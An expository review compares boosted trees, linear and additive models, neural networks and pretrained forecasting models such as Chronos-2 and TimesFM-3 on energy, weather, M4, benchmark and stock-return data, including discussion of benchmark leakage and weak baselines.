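Entries using gradient boosting won the wind and solar tracks of GEFCom2014, the two that depend most directly on the weather. *Probabilistic gradient boosting machines for GEFCom2014 wind forecasting* (Landry, Erlinger and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning wind entry, which fitted a separate boosted model for each zone and quantile. *A semi-empirical approach using gradient boosting and k-nearest neighbors regression for GEFCom2014* (Huang and Perry, 2016) describes the winning solar entry, which converted the output of a European weather model into power forecasts for three solar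 farms. It combined boosting with an average of the most similar past cases.

Regression did better on load and price. A team from the French utility EDF won both tracks with additive models and quantile regression, which Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015) describe in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*. Boosting was still competitive on prices. In a year-long rolling test on the contest's data, Barta, Borbely and colleagues (2015), in *GEFCOM 2014*, found that its error was lower than that of a classical autoregressive model with covariates.

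The physics of wind power may explain part of this split. A turbine produces nothing in light wind. As the wind strengthens, its output climbs steeply, levels off at capacity and drops to zero in a storm. Trees handle such thresholds well, and their inability to extrapolate does little harm because output always stays between zero and a fixed maximum. Load responds to temperature more smoothly, and the sum of a few smooth curves can describe it with less data than trees need. The contests did not test this explanation, and the winning teams differed in much more than their choice of model.

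Simple models again did well in the third contest, in 2017. About 100 teams took part in its qualifying match, and one of the winning teams, named "simple_but_good", used what was essentially a quantile regression, according to *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2018). Third place went to an equal average of boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, described by Smyl and Hua in *Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting* (2019). Smyl also won M4.

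These contests are weak evidence about current neural forecasters, because the first two took place before DeepAR and N-BEATS existed. More recent evidence comes from the review of earlier work in *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026). It reports that boosted trees were part of every winning solution in ASHRAE's Great Energy Predictor III, a contest on building energy use, and were again prevalent in HEFTCom, a 2024 contest on wind and solar power whose entrants had a wide choice of neural networks.

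### A linear model against networks on electricity prices

Many papers on electricity price forecasting test a new neural network on four weeks of data, against weak baselines. To set a proper standard for such tests, *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) compared a strong linear model with a strong neural network in five markets, with two years of test data in each.

The linear model, LEAR, has a separate equation for each hour $h$ of the day. It predicts the price on day $d$ from 247 inputs $x_{d,i}$:

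$$\hat p_{d,h} = \sum_{i=1}^{247} \theta_{h,i}\, x_{d,i}$$

The inputs are the 24 hourly prices of four earlier days (96 values), hourly forecasts of two related quantities, such as load and wind power, for three days (144 values), and seven weekday indicators. With so many inputs, ordinary regression would fit noise. LEAR therefore uses the LASSO, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_d (p_{d,h} - \hat p_{d,h})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{247} |\theta_{h,i}|$$

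The second term penalizes each coefficient in proportion to its size, so an input that hardly reduces the error gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The neural network is a plain feed-forward network that outputs all 24 prices together. An automatic search of 1,500 trials chose the network's inputs and settings before the test period. Both models were refitted daily during the test.

The table gives the mean absolute error divided by that of a simple forecast, which repeats the price from the same hour a week earlier. Each ensemble averages the forecasts of four models. The four LEAR models differ in the length of their training data, from eight weeks to four years, and the four neural networks come from separate searches.

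| Market | Best single LEAR | LEAR ensemble | Best single network | Network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 0.472 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.403 |
| PJM (United States) | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.467 | 0.439 |
| Belgium | 0.649 | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| France | 0.580 | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.533 |
| Germany | 0.431 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.377 |

The network ensemble had the lowest error in all five markets, 2 to 8% below the LEAR ensemble. It was significantly more accurate than every other model in every market on a Giacomini–White test, which checks whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. This is one of the clearest wins for a network trained on a single dataset, because the LEAR ensemble is a strong baseline and the test period was long.

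The network ensemble's advantage is small, though, and depends partly on averaging, since the LEAR ensemble had a lower absolute error than 11 of the 20 individual networks. It also depends on the error measure. The networks minimised absolute error in training, while LEAR minimised squared error. On squared error, the LEAR ensemble did better in Belgium and France, with a 9% lower root mean squared error in France.

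On a laptop, one daily refit took 1 to 10 seconds for LEAR and 2 to 5 minutes for a neural network. Refitting an ensemble took 20 to 25 seconds for LEAR and 8 to 20 minutes for networks. Even 20 minutes is fast enough for an auction held once a day, so computing time is a reason to prefer LEAR only when decisions must follow within seconds.

The comparison did not include boosted trees, but Obermeier and colleagues cite an earlier study of six years of Belgian electricity prices that did. In that study, a feed-forward network had an sMAPE of 12.3%, compared with 13.7 to 13.9% for boosted trees and 14.7 to 15.3% for random forests.

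### When demand suddenly changes

French electricity demand fell about 10% below its historical trend in the autumn of 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine and maintenance problems at French nuclear plants had pushed prices to a record. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) used that winter to test WeaKL, a method that builds prior knowledge into a model as mathematical constraints. These constraints can include physical equations, but the only one used for French demand was that the forecast is a sum of separate effects from temperature, calendar and past demand.

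The online version lets the size of each effect drift over time:

$$\hat y_t = h_0(t) + \sum_{\ell} \big(1 + h_\ell(t)\big)\, g_\ell(x_{\ell,t})$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the effect of input $\ell$ learned from the past, and the functions $h$ are slow corrections that the model re-estimates as new data arrive. If the effect of cold weather was 10 gigawatts and households now heat less, an $h_\ell$ of −0.1 reduces it to 9 gigawatts. The table shows root mean squared errors from September 2022 to February 2023, including holidays.

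| Model | Error (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Same time the day before | 4.0 |
| Boosted additive model | 2.6 |
| Random forest | 2.5 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.4 |
| Ordinary additive model | 2.3 |
| Additive WeaKL, not updated | 1.95 |
| Additive model updated by a Kalman filter | 1.4 |
| Online WeaKL | 1.14 |

Updating the effects cut WeaKL's error by 42%. Among the models that kept their old effects, the errors overlapped, and the choice between a forest, boosting and seasonal ARIMA made little difference. The static WeaKL overestimated demand throughout the period because it was trained on years when people used more electricity. The forests and the boosted model had no such correction, so the table doesn't show that trees forecast load badly. The boosted model also used curves rather than trees, and the comparison included no deep network.

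A contest to forecast electricity load after the Covid-19 lockdowns had a similar result, and this one included a neural network. The winner, again an additive model that kept adapting, had an average error of 10.9. One team using boosting and another using a deep residual network each had an average error of 12.3.

### Pretrained models against trees in FETS

Most energy studies cover one kind of data, so a model may do well only because it suits that kind. FETS covers 54 series in nine categories, from national load to car charging. Obermeier and colleagues trained and tuned XGBoost and random forests on each series and compared them with pretrained networks. The networks received only a recent stretch of the series and, in some runs, covariates such as archived weather forecasts. The models forecast one to three days ahead, mostly in 15-minute steps.

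The score is the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the actual values. The table gives medians for a recursive and a joint version of XGBoost and for Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon.

| Data | XGBoost, recursive | XGBoost, joint | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2 with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | 0.508 | 0.596 | 0.562 | 0.347 |
| National and industrial load | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
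| Market prices | 0.462 | 0.465 | 0.331 | 0.308 |
| Household load | 0.985 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| All nine categories | 0.611 | 0.644 | 0.573 | 0.472 |

Chronos-2 with covariates had a 23% lower median error than the better XGBoost version. Its average rank over the 54 series was significantly better than any tree model's. Covariates mattered most for wind and solar power, where they cut Chronos-2's error by 38%. Without them, it was less accurate than the recursive XGBoost, which had the weather forecasts. On household load, covariates did not help, and the joint XGBoost matched Chronos-2.

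On household load, changing XGBoost from recursive to joint forecasting reduced its error by a fifth. This may be partly because a recursive model has to feed its own output back in up to 288 times to cover three days. The joint version also minimised squared error, which is closer to the final scoring metric, and this may have contributed to the improvement.

Other choices in FETS may have made the trees less accurate. The search for their settings used at most 5,000 time steps, or 52 days of 15-minute data, which cannot cover both winter and summer. Obermeier and colleagues also trained each tree model once and did not update it during the test, whereas a pretrained model receives fresh data with every forecast. The French results suggest that this difference can matter a great deal when behaviour changes. However, the trees had the full training history and automatically selected inputs,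 while the pretrained models needed only about three weeks of history.

None of the 54 series appears in the pretrained models' disclosed training data. On the series least likely to have leaked, Chronos-2 still led XGBoost by 0.38 to 0.46. But an earlier study of prices in five European markets, which Obermeier and colleagues cite, found that models trained for the task consistently beat pretrained ones, though the pretrained ones had no covariates. FETS doesn't include classical models or networks trained on each series, so it doesn't test whether a well-tuned LEAR would have matched the pretrained models on prices.

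In every column, the results differ far more between kinds of data than between models. The typical error was about 4% for national and industrial load and 79% for households. Obermeier and colleagues found that the error fell as they added more series together, just as sales totals in M5 were easier to forecast than sales of single products.

*Novel Data-Driven Models Applied to Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting* (Lopez-Martin, Sanchez-Esguevillas and colleagues, 2021) tested many models on three years of hourly load from Soria, a small Spanish city. Linear regression was among the best for the first few hours ahead, and ensembles of small deep networks were best on average over the whole horizon. This fits the pattern in the M3 re-runs, but the study covered only one city and left out ARIMA and similar models, so it doesn't show how often the pattern holds.

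### Weather at a single station

Weather forecasting covers several different tasks, and neural networks' success at one is weak evidence that they will succeed at the others. The simplest task is to forecast a station's readings from its own past, which is what the weather dataset in the architecture benchmarks requires. The main difficulty is missing information, since tomorrow's rain may still be over the sea 800 kilometres away, where the station has no instruments.

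A better model cannot recover that information, which may be why the tuned models in those benchmarks differed so little on this dataset. In practice, a forecaster would start from a weather model that covers the surrounding region.

### Correcting physical weather models

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture in each. Its forecasts have systematic errors at particular places. If a station lies in a narrow valley that the grid smooths over, the forecast may be two degrees too warm on most clear nights. Forecasters correct such errors with statistical models trained on past forecasts and the observations that followed, in a step called post-processing.

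Weather centres usually run the physical model many times from slightly different starting points, which gives an ensemble of forecasts with a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$. The standard regression method turns these into a normal distribution for the temperature:

$$T \sim \mathcal{N}(a + b\,m,\; c + d\,s^2)$$

The four coefficients correct the ensemble's average error and its spread, which is usually too narrow. For the valley station, $a$ might be −2 and $b$ might be 1.

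Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural Networks for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, compared this regression with random forests, boosting and neural networks. They used each method to correct temperature forecasts made two days ahead for about 500 German stations, and tested the results on data from 2016. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to a whole distribution and is in degrees Celsius.

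| Method | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model, uncorrected | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Regression, one for all stations | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Regression, one per station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, with extra inputs chosen by boosting | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, one per station | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Network for all stations, without station codes | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Network for all stations, with station codes | 0.82 | 0.78 |

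The best network beat the other methods with either training period. Its advantage came largely from station codes, a few learned numbers that describe each station. Depth doesn't explain the result, since the network has only one hidden layer. The codes let one network use the data from every station and still treat the valley differently from the coast. The forest was trained on each station separately, and it did worse than plain regression with one year of data but came within 4% of the network with nine.

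Schulz and Lerch (2022) also found networks of this kind the most accurate in a later comparison of eight methods for forecasting wind gusts at 175 German stations (*Machine Learning Methods for Postprocessing Ensemble Forecasts of Wind Gusts*). Boosted trees have succeeded in closely related work. More than 160 teams entered a 2013–14 contest to predict solar energy in Oklahoma from a weather model's output, and every winning method used boosted trees.

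### Forecasting the whole atmosphere

Some networks now replace the physical model's calculation itself. The best known is Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) presented in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. GraphCast describes the atmosphere by 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, at each of about a million points on a global grid. From the current state and the one six hours earlier, it predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in to make the next, reaching a ten-day forecast in 40 steps.

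GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. It produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. Its successor, GenCast, produces an ensemble of forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) found GenCast better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

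Neural weather models are weak at forecasting rare events. A network trained on squared error predicts an average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out storms. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for heat, cold and wind. The networks tended to underestimate events more severe than any in their training data.

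At the start of 2026, ECMWF and the US weather agency NOAA were both running neural models alongside their physical ones. ECMWF put its own neural model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added a neural ensemble in July. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. NOAA reported that one forecast from the new model needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physical model, but that the new model was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

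The networks also still depend on physical models. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physical model. Each new forecast starts from data produced in a similar way.

### Why networks win on the grid

GraphCast's training data cover 39 years, or about 57,000 snapshots of roughly 236 million values each, while an hourly electricity meter records about 35,000 values in four years. Weather also follows the same physical laws everywhere, so examples from one place help a model forecast another, and the present state of the atmosphere largely determines the next six hours. Household electricity use depends on decisions, such as when to switch on an oven, that no comparable law predicts.

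This contrast fits the view that networks need plentiful data with a strong common structure. It is weak evidence for any one part of that view, because the amount of data, the noise, the physical laws and the information from neighbouring places all change together. The post-processing experiment is more informative because Rasp and Lerch changed only the length of the training period. Using nine years of data instead of one reduced the error of the flexible models, by 15% for the forest and 5% for the best network, but did not improve the simple regression.

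A neural network can forecast electricity prices better than a strong linear model without an enormous dataset. The price networks trained on four years of data from one market, about 1,460 days. They had good covariates and 24 related prices to predict each day, and they beat the linear model by a few per cent. For French load in 2022, a modest additive model's ability to adapt made a larger difference than this margin.

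## Pretrained forecasting models against classical models and trees

In FETS, Chronos-2 beat XGBoost zero-shot, meaning without any fitting to the energy series. On public benchmarks, the best pretrained models now beat classical models and boosted trees by a clear margin. The margin shrinks, and sometimes disappears, on data recorded after the pretrained models were trained or against carefully fitted competing models.

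### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million weights, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that its training data contain more than a trillion time points. According to *Foundation or Formula?*, the real data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search volumes up to the end of 2022 and a public collection assembled for pretraining. The rest are program-generated (synthetic) series and altered copies of real ones.

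Suppose a shop has 400 days of sales and wants a forecast for the next 28. TimesFM-3 rescales the series and cuts it into patches of 32 days, which gives 13 tokens, one of them partly empty. It adds blank tokens for the future and passes all the tokens through 20 layers of attention. The network fills in all the blanks at once, whereas earlier versions forecast one patch at a time and fed each forecast back in. For each future day it outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the middle one is the point forecast.

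The shop can also supply other series. Some, such as visitor numbers, are known only for the past, while others, such as planned promotions, are also known for the future. Each series becomes another row of tokens. Half of the attention works along each row, from past to present, and the other half works across the rows at the same point in time. A promotion token also contains the patches that follow it, so the network receives the coming promotions as input. In Jain and Sen's ice-cream seller example, the forecast rises by about 20% on promotion days.

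None of this changes TimesFM-3's weights, whereas ARIMA would estimate a handful of coefficients from the 400 days. The user doesn't even have to specify that the data have a weekly cycle. TimesFM-3 has to forecast this shop's sales using patterns it learned from other data. The licence allows only non-commercial use of the weights.

Chronos-2 is about a third of the size, at 120 million weights. The user groups related series, or a target with its covariates, and attention passes information only within each group. Its developers trained it to use relationships between series largely on synthetic data, which they made by imposing dependencies on single series.

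TabPFN-TS works more like boosted trees because it forecasts from a table. It turns a series into a table with one row per time step and columns for the date and any known covariates. Its network, TabPFN, is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. The network receives the past rows with their values and the future rows without them, and predicts the missing values. It does this without further training, whereas a boosted-tree program would first have to fit hundreds of trees to the same table.

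### Scores on public benchmarks

GIFT-Eval, the most widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, has 97 tasks from 55 datasets. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's error on GIFT-Eval with that of the seasonal naive forecast for each of eight kinds of series. TimesFM-3's error is 30 to 49% lower than the naive forecast's at short horizons and 16 to 37% lower at long ones. Classical models do far worse. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that an automatic version of Theta has a MASE 9% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's and a quantile loss 24% higher.

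The other large benchmark, fev-bench, includes covariates in 46 of its 100 tasks and tests boosted trees among its models. Shchur and colleagues report a skill score, the average reduction in error compared with the seasonal naive forecast. They average the error ratios geometrically, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out.

| Model | Kind | Reduction in MASE | Reduction in quantile loss | Seconds per 100 series |
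|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 30.2% | 42.2% | 1.9 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | Pretrained on tables | 29.8% | 41.5% | 109.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 26.5% | 38.9% | 0.3 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Network trained on each task | 20.5% | 32.2% | 828.8 |
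| Statistical ensemble | Classical | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |

Chronos-2's MASE is about 15% lower than that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program similar to LightGBM, and 23% lower than the statistical ensemble's. Its quantile loss is 32% lower than CatBoost's, so trees are much closer to the pretrained models on point forecasts than on forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. TimesFM-3 came out after these results, and Jain and Sen report that it ranks first among pretrained models on the GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME benchmarks.

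fev-bench and Chronos-2 share several authors, including Shchur, so the fev-bench results call for some caution, though a rival company's model now leads that benchmark. The same caution applies to BOOM, a benchmark of software-monitoring data from Datadog. Datadog's own model, Toto, has a scaled MASE of 0.617 on the *BOOM leaderboard*, against 0.824 for automatic ARIMA and 0.842 for ETS. Toto had an advantage because it was trained on Datadog's data, but the general-purpose models from Amazon, Google and Salesforce score between 0.71 and 0.74, still clearly better than ARIMA.

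Covariates account for part of the lead. On the 42 fev-bench tasks whose covariates change over time, using them cut quantile loss by about 10% for Chronos-2 and 13% for TabPFN-TS. On the 35 tasks with more than one target, forecasting several related series together cut Chronos-2's loss by only about 1%.

Pretrained models also tend to be better calibrated, meaning that the share of outcomes below each forecast quantile is closer to what it should be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler et al., 2026) found this consistently for five pretrained models compared with two competitive baselines. But on 1,000 monthly M4 series in *Foundation or Formula?*, an ensemble of three classical models was better calibrated than TimesFM-3. The range that should contain 80% of outcomes contained 80.1% for the ensemble and 76.5% for TimesFM-3.

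The top entries on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard now combine several models. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes an entry that weights the forecasts of ten pretrained models separately for each window, using a method based on FFORMA, the M4 runner-up. In July 2026 the company Racine.ai blended that entry with three other models at fixed weights, and *RacineCast-1* reports that the blend took first place. The company had prepared 28 candidate blends and published one. Hyndman's criticism applies to comparing such a blend with a single ARIMA model.

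### Test data in the training data

A pretrained model can score well on a benchmark because the test series were in its training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets used for 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only about 24 (6%) had not been used to train any of the models.

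Developers cannot easily avoid the overlap, because public datasets circulate under several names and in altered forms. The electricity dataset in the architecture benchmarks has at least three names, and "Elecdemand" is the Australian electricity demand data divided by 1,000. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on the Australian data, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested zero-shot on it, so the four models cannot be compared fairly on that dataset. Meyer and colleagues also cite cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

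The 6% figure counts datasets that none of the 22 models used, because comparing all 22 at once requires data that is new to every one of them. Any one model used far fewer datasets than the 22 did together, and some developers trained only on the early part of a series and tested on the rest. The figure therefore shows that a shared clean test is nearly impossible with old public data, but it doesn't measure how much leakage affected any particular score.

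Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of March 2020 has learned the shape of that crash. It could then reproduce the fall when forecasting American share prices from February 2020, even if its training data included no American prices. Even with a separate test dataset, the test period has to be later than all the training data to prevent this.

Benchmarks handle overlap between training and test data in several ways. GIFT-Eval comes with its own training collection, which excludes the test datasets. TIME uses datasets that had not been used in earlier evaluations. For fev-bench, model developers must declare which tasks overlap with their training data, and Shchur and colleagues replace the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that has no overlap. The declared overlap was 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0,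 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. When they instead dropped the ten tasks on which any model other than Moirai-2.0 had overlap, the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

If the declarations are right, that check is reassuring about direct leakage, but it does not address indirect leakage. Shchur and colleagues accept that only hidden test data or live forecasts solve this problem completely. They consider both impractical for everyday development, because hidden data keep researchers from finding out where their model fails, and live forecasts can take months to score.

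### Series recorded after training

Researchers can test a pretrained model on recent data from after its training data ends, without waiting for future data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this with series from 2026, so the pretrained models' wins on those series cannot come from memorised answers.

Pretrained models compare less favourably on economic data. *Foundation or Formula?* forecast 101 monthly American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical ensemble at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. TimesFM-3's average was worse because in a few series it extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. Its median error was close to ARIMA's, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. All 101 series cover the same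 18 months of one economy, so they provide much less evidence than 101 independent series would.

An earlier study of the same database, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2025), reached a similar conclusion with older models. Only two of the five pretrained models it tested, Moirai and TimesFM, could compete with a simple autoregression. Those two were about as accurate as the larger econometric models or slightly worse, and they occasionally produced unreasonable forecasts. Three of the five, including Moirai, had many of the test series in their training data. This leakage should have helped them, so their failure to beat the larger econometric models counts more heavily against them.

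### Are the classical baselines too weak?

In a 2024 review of pretrained models, forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir found that statistical methods were badly implemented, selectively reported or missing. Hyndman considers these poor baselines the biggest problem Bergmeir identified. In a talk the same year, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir (2024) added that training on ever more data does not always help and that inadequate evaluation can hide this. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* also criticizes the use of suboptimal statistical models and the risk of overlap between training and test data.

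The choice of software alone can make a classical model look less accurate than it is. *Foundation or Formula?* ran automatic exponential smoothing on one set of simulated series in both the Python library StatsForecast and the R package forecast. StatsForecast gave a MASE of 2.41 and forecast gave 1.04, because StatsForecast's search had chosen a seasonal pattern that barely adapted. The two programs mostly agreed elsewhere. But Shchur and colleagues also used StatsForecast for their classical models, and a failure of this kind would probably go unnoticed in a benchmark with thousands of automatic fits.

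Differences in data frequency may explain why Theta scored poorly on GIFT-Eval after easily beating a seasonal naive forecast in M3. Only seven of GIFT-Eval's 55 datasets are monthly, quarterly or yearly, the frequencies that made up nearly all of M3. Many of the others are hourly or finer and can have both a daily and a weekly cycle, but Theta handles only one.

A better baseline for such data is a linear model with many lags. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression outperformed Chronos Base and many deep networks on GIFT-Eval. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* that simple linear models consistently beat well-known pretrained models on cloud computing data, where some pretrained models suddenly produced erratic output. On BOOM,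 which covers similar data, pretrained models beat classical ones, but the classical models there were ARIMA, ETS and Theta, with no linear regression on many lags.

These results concern older models. Chronos Base dates from 2024, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 are considerably better. The objection that the baselines are weak also applies less to fev-bench, whose statistical ensemble combines the same kinds of model as the entry that came sixth in M4. Even shakoist, in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, concedes that the latest pretrained models beat statistical baselines on fev-bench. A tuned linear regression would be a useful addition to the benchmark.

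### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, built SimpleTimeBench to expose failures that benchmark averages hide. It generates series from 28 simple processes, such as a straight line, a sine wave, exponential growth and pure noise. They tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto. All three forecast exponential growth badly, flattening the curve, and their forecasts of trends and cycles were biased towards the historical average.

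The more surprising failure was on a test of leading indicators, in which a covariate is an exact copy of the target that runs ahead of it, so its latest values are the target's next values. Copying the covariate therefore gives a perfect forecast, even of a random walk. Chronos-2 made almost no use of the covariate on random walks. Its error, as a multiple of the error from repeating the last value, was 1.02 without the covariate and 0.98 with it.

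Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Chronos-2 further to see whether it could learn these patterns. Training on exponential series cut its errors on them by more than half, so rescaling the input does not make such growth impossible to forecast. Training on leading indicators cut the errors there by 17 to 24%. Training on all 28 processes together reduced the percentage error by only about 5%, with smaller gains on the other measures. The researchers suspect a limit in the architecture, but say that longer or different training might overcome it.

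The tests also included two real series. The first was the flow of the Delaware River at two places about 100 miles apart, a distance the water travels in roughly 14 hours. The second was Nvidia's share price, with the future price itself as the covariate, which would be unknown in a real forecast. The comparison was with a DLinear model with 840 weights, trained on each series. The table gives the MASE.

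| Series | DLinear alone | DLinear with indicator | Chronos-2 alone | Chronos-2 with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Nvidia share price | 11.29 | 4.29 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

DLinear made much better use of the upstream gauge than Chronos-2 did, but the two models were almost equally accurate on the river with it, because Chronos-2 had been far more accurate without it. The share-price test shows Chronos-2's weakness with leading indicators more clearly, though it doesn't correspond to a practical task. Neither result contradicts the gains from covariates on fev-bench, where many covariates, such as promotions and holidays, are known in advance, so the network has a value for the day it is forecasting. With a leading indicator, the network must also infer the delay.

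*Foundation or Formula?* found a related failure in TimesFM-3, which was not part of SimpleTimeBench. In one simulation, a series grew along an S-shaped curve and then stayed near 200. TimesFM-3 forecast a decline to 128 over the next 48 steps, and Chronos-2 forecast a decline to 146. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, against 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

In the same study, TimesFM-3 was the safest choice for forecasts 12 steps ahead. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times and the other classical methods' went higher. Much of that gap comes from two cases with only two years of monthly history. Without them, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. A company that has to forecast thousands of unfamiliar series a few steps ahead may benefit more from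 avoiding large errors than from having the lowest error on any one kind of series.

### Close comparisons on the M4 data

The M4 series can be used to compare current pretrained models with the best entries from the 2018 competition. *Foundation or Formula?* scored them on the official test period of 1,000 long monthly series, using M4's measure, the OWA.

| Forecast | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.831 |
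| Smyl's hybrid (first in M4) | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

Three of the pretrained models beat every individual classical model but only narrowly beat the average of three classical models' forecasts. FFORMA, which uses boosted trees to weight classical forecasts, still beats them all. It was trained on thousands of M4 series, while the pretrained models had no training for this task. But the M4 data have been public since 2018, so parts of them may have entered the pretraining data.

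The pretrained models' lead is largest when histories are short. The same study cut each series to its last 24 or 48 months before forecasting and obtained these values of MASE:

| History | TiRex | TimesFM-3 | Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.027 | 1.046 | 1.096 | 1.175 |
| 48 months | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 1.019 |
| Full (median 281 months) | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.939 |

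In simulations with two years of history, where each calendar month appears only twice, the automatic classical programs almost never fitted a seasonal model, even when the series had a strong yearly pattern. A pretrained model was trained on many series with yearly patterns, which may be why it can continue one after two repetitions. With four years of data, the average of three classical models was about as accurate as the pretrained model.

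A pretrained model and a small linear one performed about equally well on daily M4 data. *The Complexity Router* (Soni, Guduguntla and Das, 2026) compared the original Chronos with DLinear on 2,537 series. Chronos had a slightly lower MASE (1.206 against 1.233) and did better on 50.3% of the series. Both models received only the last 30 days of each series, although every series had at least 93. This may have held back Chronos, which can use much longer inputs.

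The ranking varies across their other datasets. On hourly road traffic, TimesFM-2.5 beat DLinear (0.621 against 1.118). On the electricity-transformer data in ETTh1, both networks trained on the dataset (0.856 for PatchTST and 0.927 for DLinear) beat both pretrained models (1.046 and 1.102). However, Meyer and colleagues found signs that the first TimesFM had been trained on hourly traffic data. If TimesFM-2.5 was too, its lead on the traffic dataset is weak evidence of how well it would forecast traffic on roads outside its training data.

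Neither Chronos nor DLinear is better on every M4 Daily series, so Soni and colleagues tried to choose between them for each series before forecasting. Their rule uses four features of the series' history, such as how closely it resembles itself one week earlier. With this rule, they used Chronos for 32% of the series and DLinear for the rest, and the MASE was 1.179, lower than with either model alone. Always choosing the better model would have given 1.072, so the features identify it only some of the time.

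The rule also saves computing time. In their measurements, TimesFM-2.5 forecast 3.5 series per second on a graphics processor, while DLinear forecast 7,870 on an ordinary processor. They warn that the pretrained model may have run inefficiently, one series at a time. The fev-bench timings support this, since they imply about 50 series per second for the same model on a different processor. At that speed, a retailer with 30,000 series would wait ten minutes, which rarely matters for a daily forecast. Fitting the statistical ensemble to the same series would take about 12 hours at its fev-bench speed.

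### Stock returns: pretrained models against CatBoost

Share returns are a hard test of transfer because they have hardly any of the trends and cycles that are common in the pretraining data. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) found that pretrained models were good defaults for individual shares when data are scarce, but their gains over a random walk were few and small.

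Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) ran a much larger test in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*. They forecast the next day's return of US shares from 2001 to 2023, using between 5 and 512 past daily returns as inputs, and refitted CatBoost every year on all the earlier data. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of always forecasting zero, so a negative score is worse than forecasting zero. With 512 days of input, CatBoost scored −0.03% and the large version of Chronos −1.37%. With five days, the scores were −0.25% and −46.86%.

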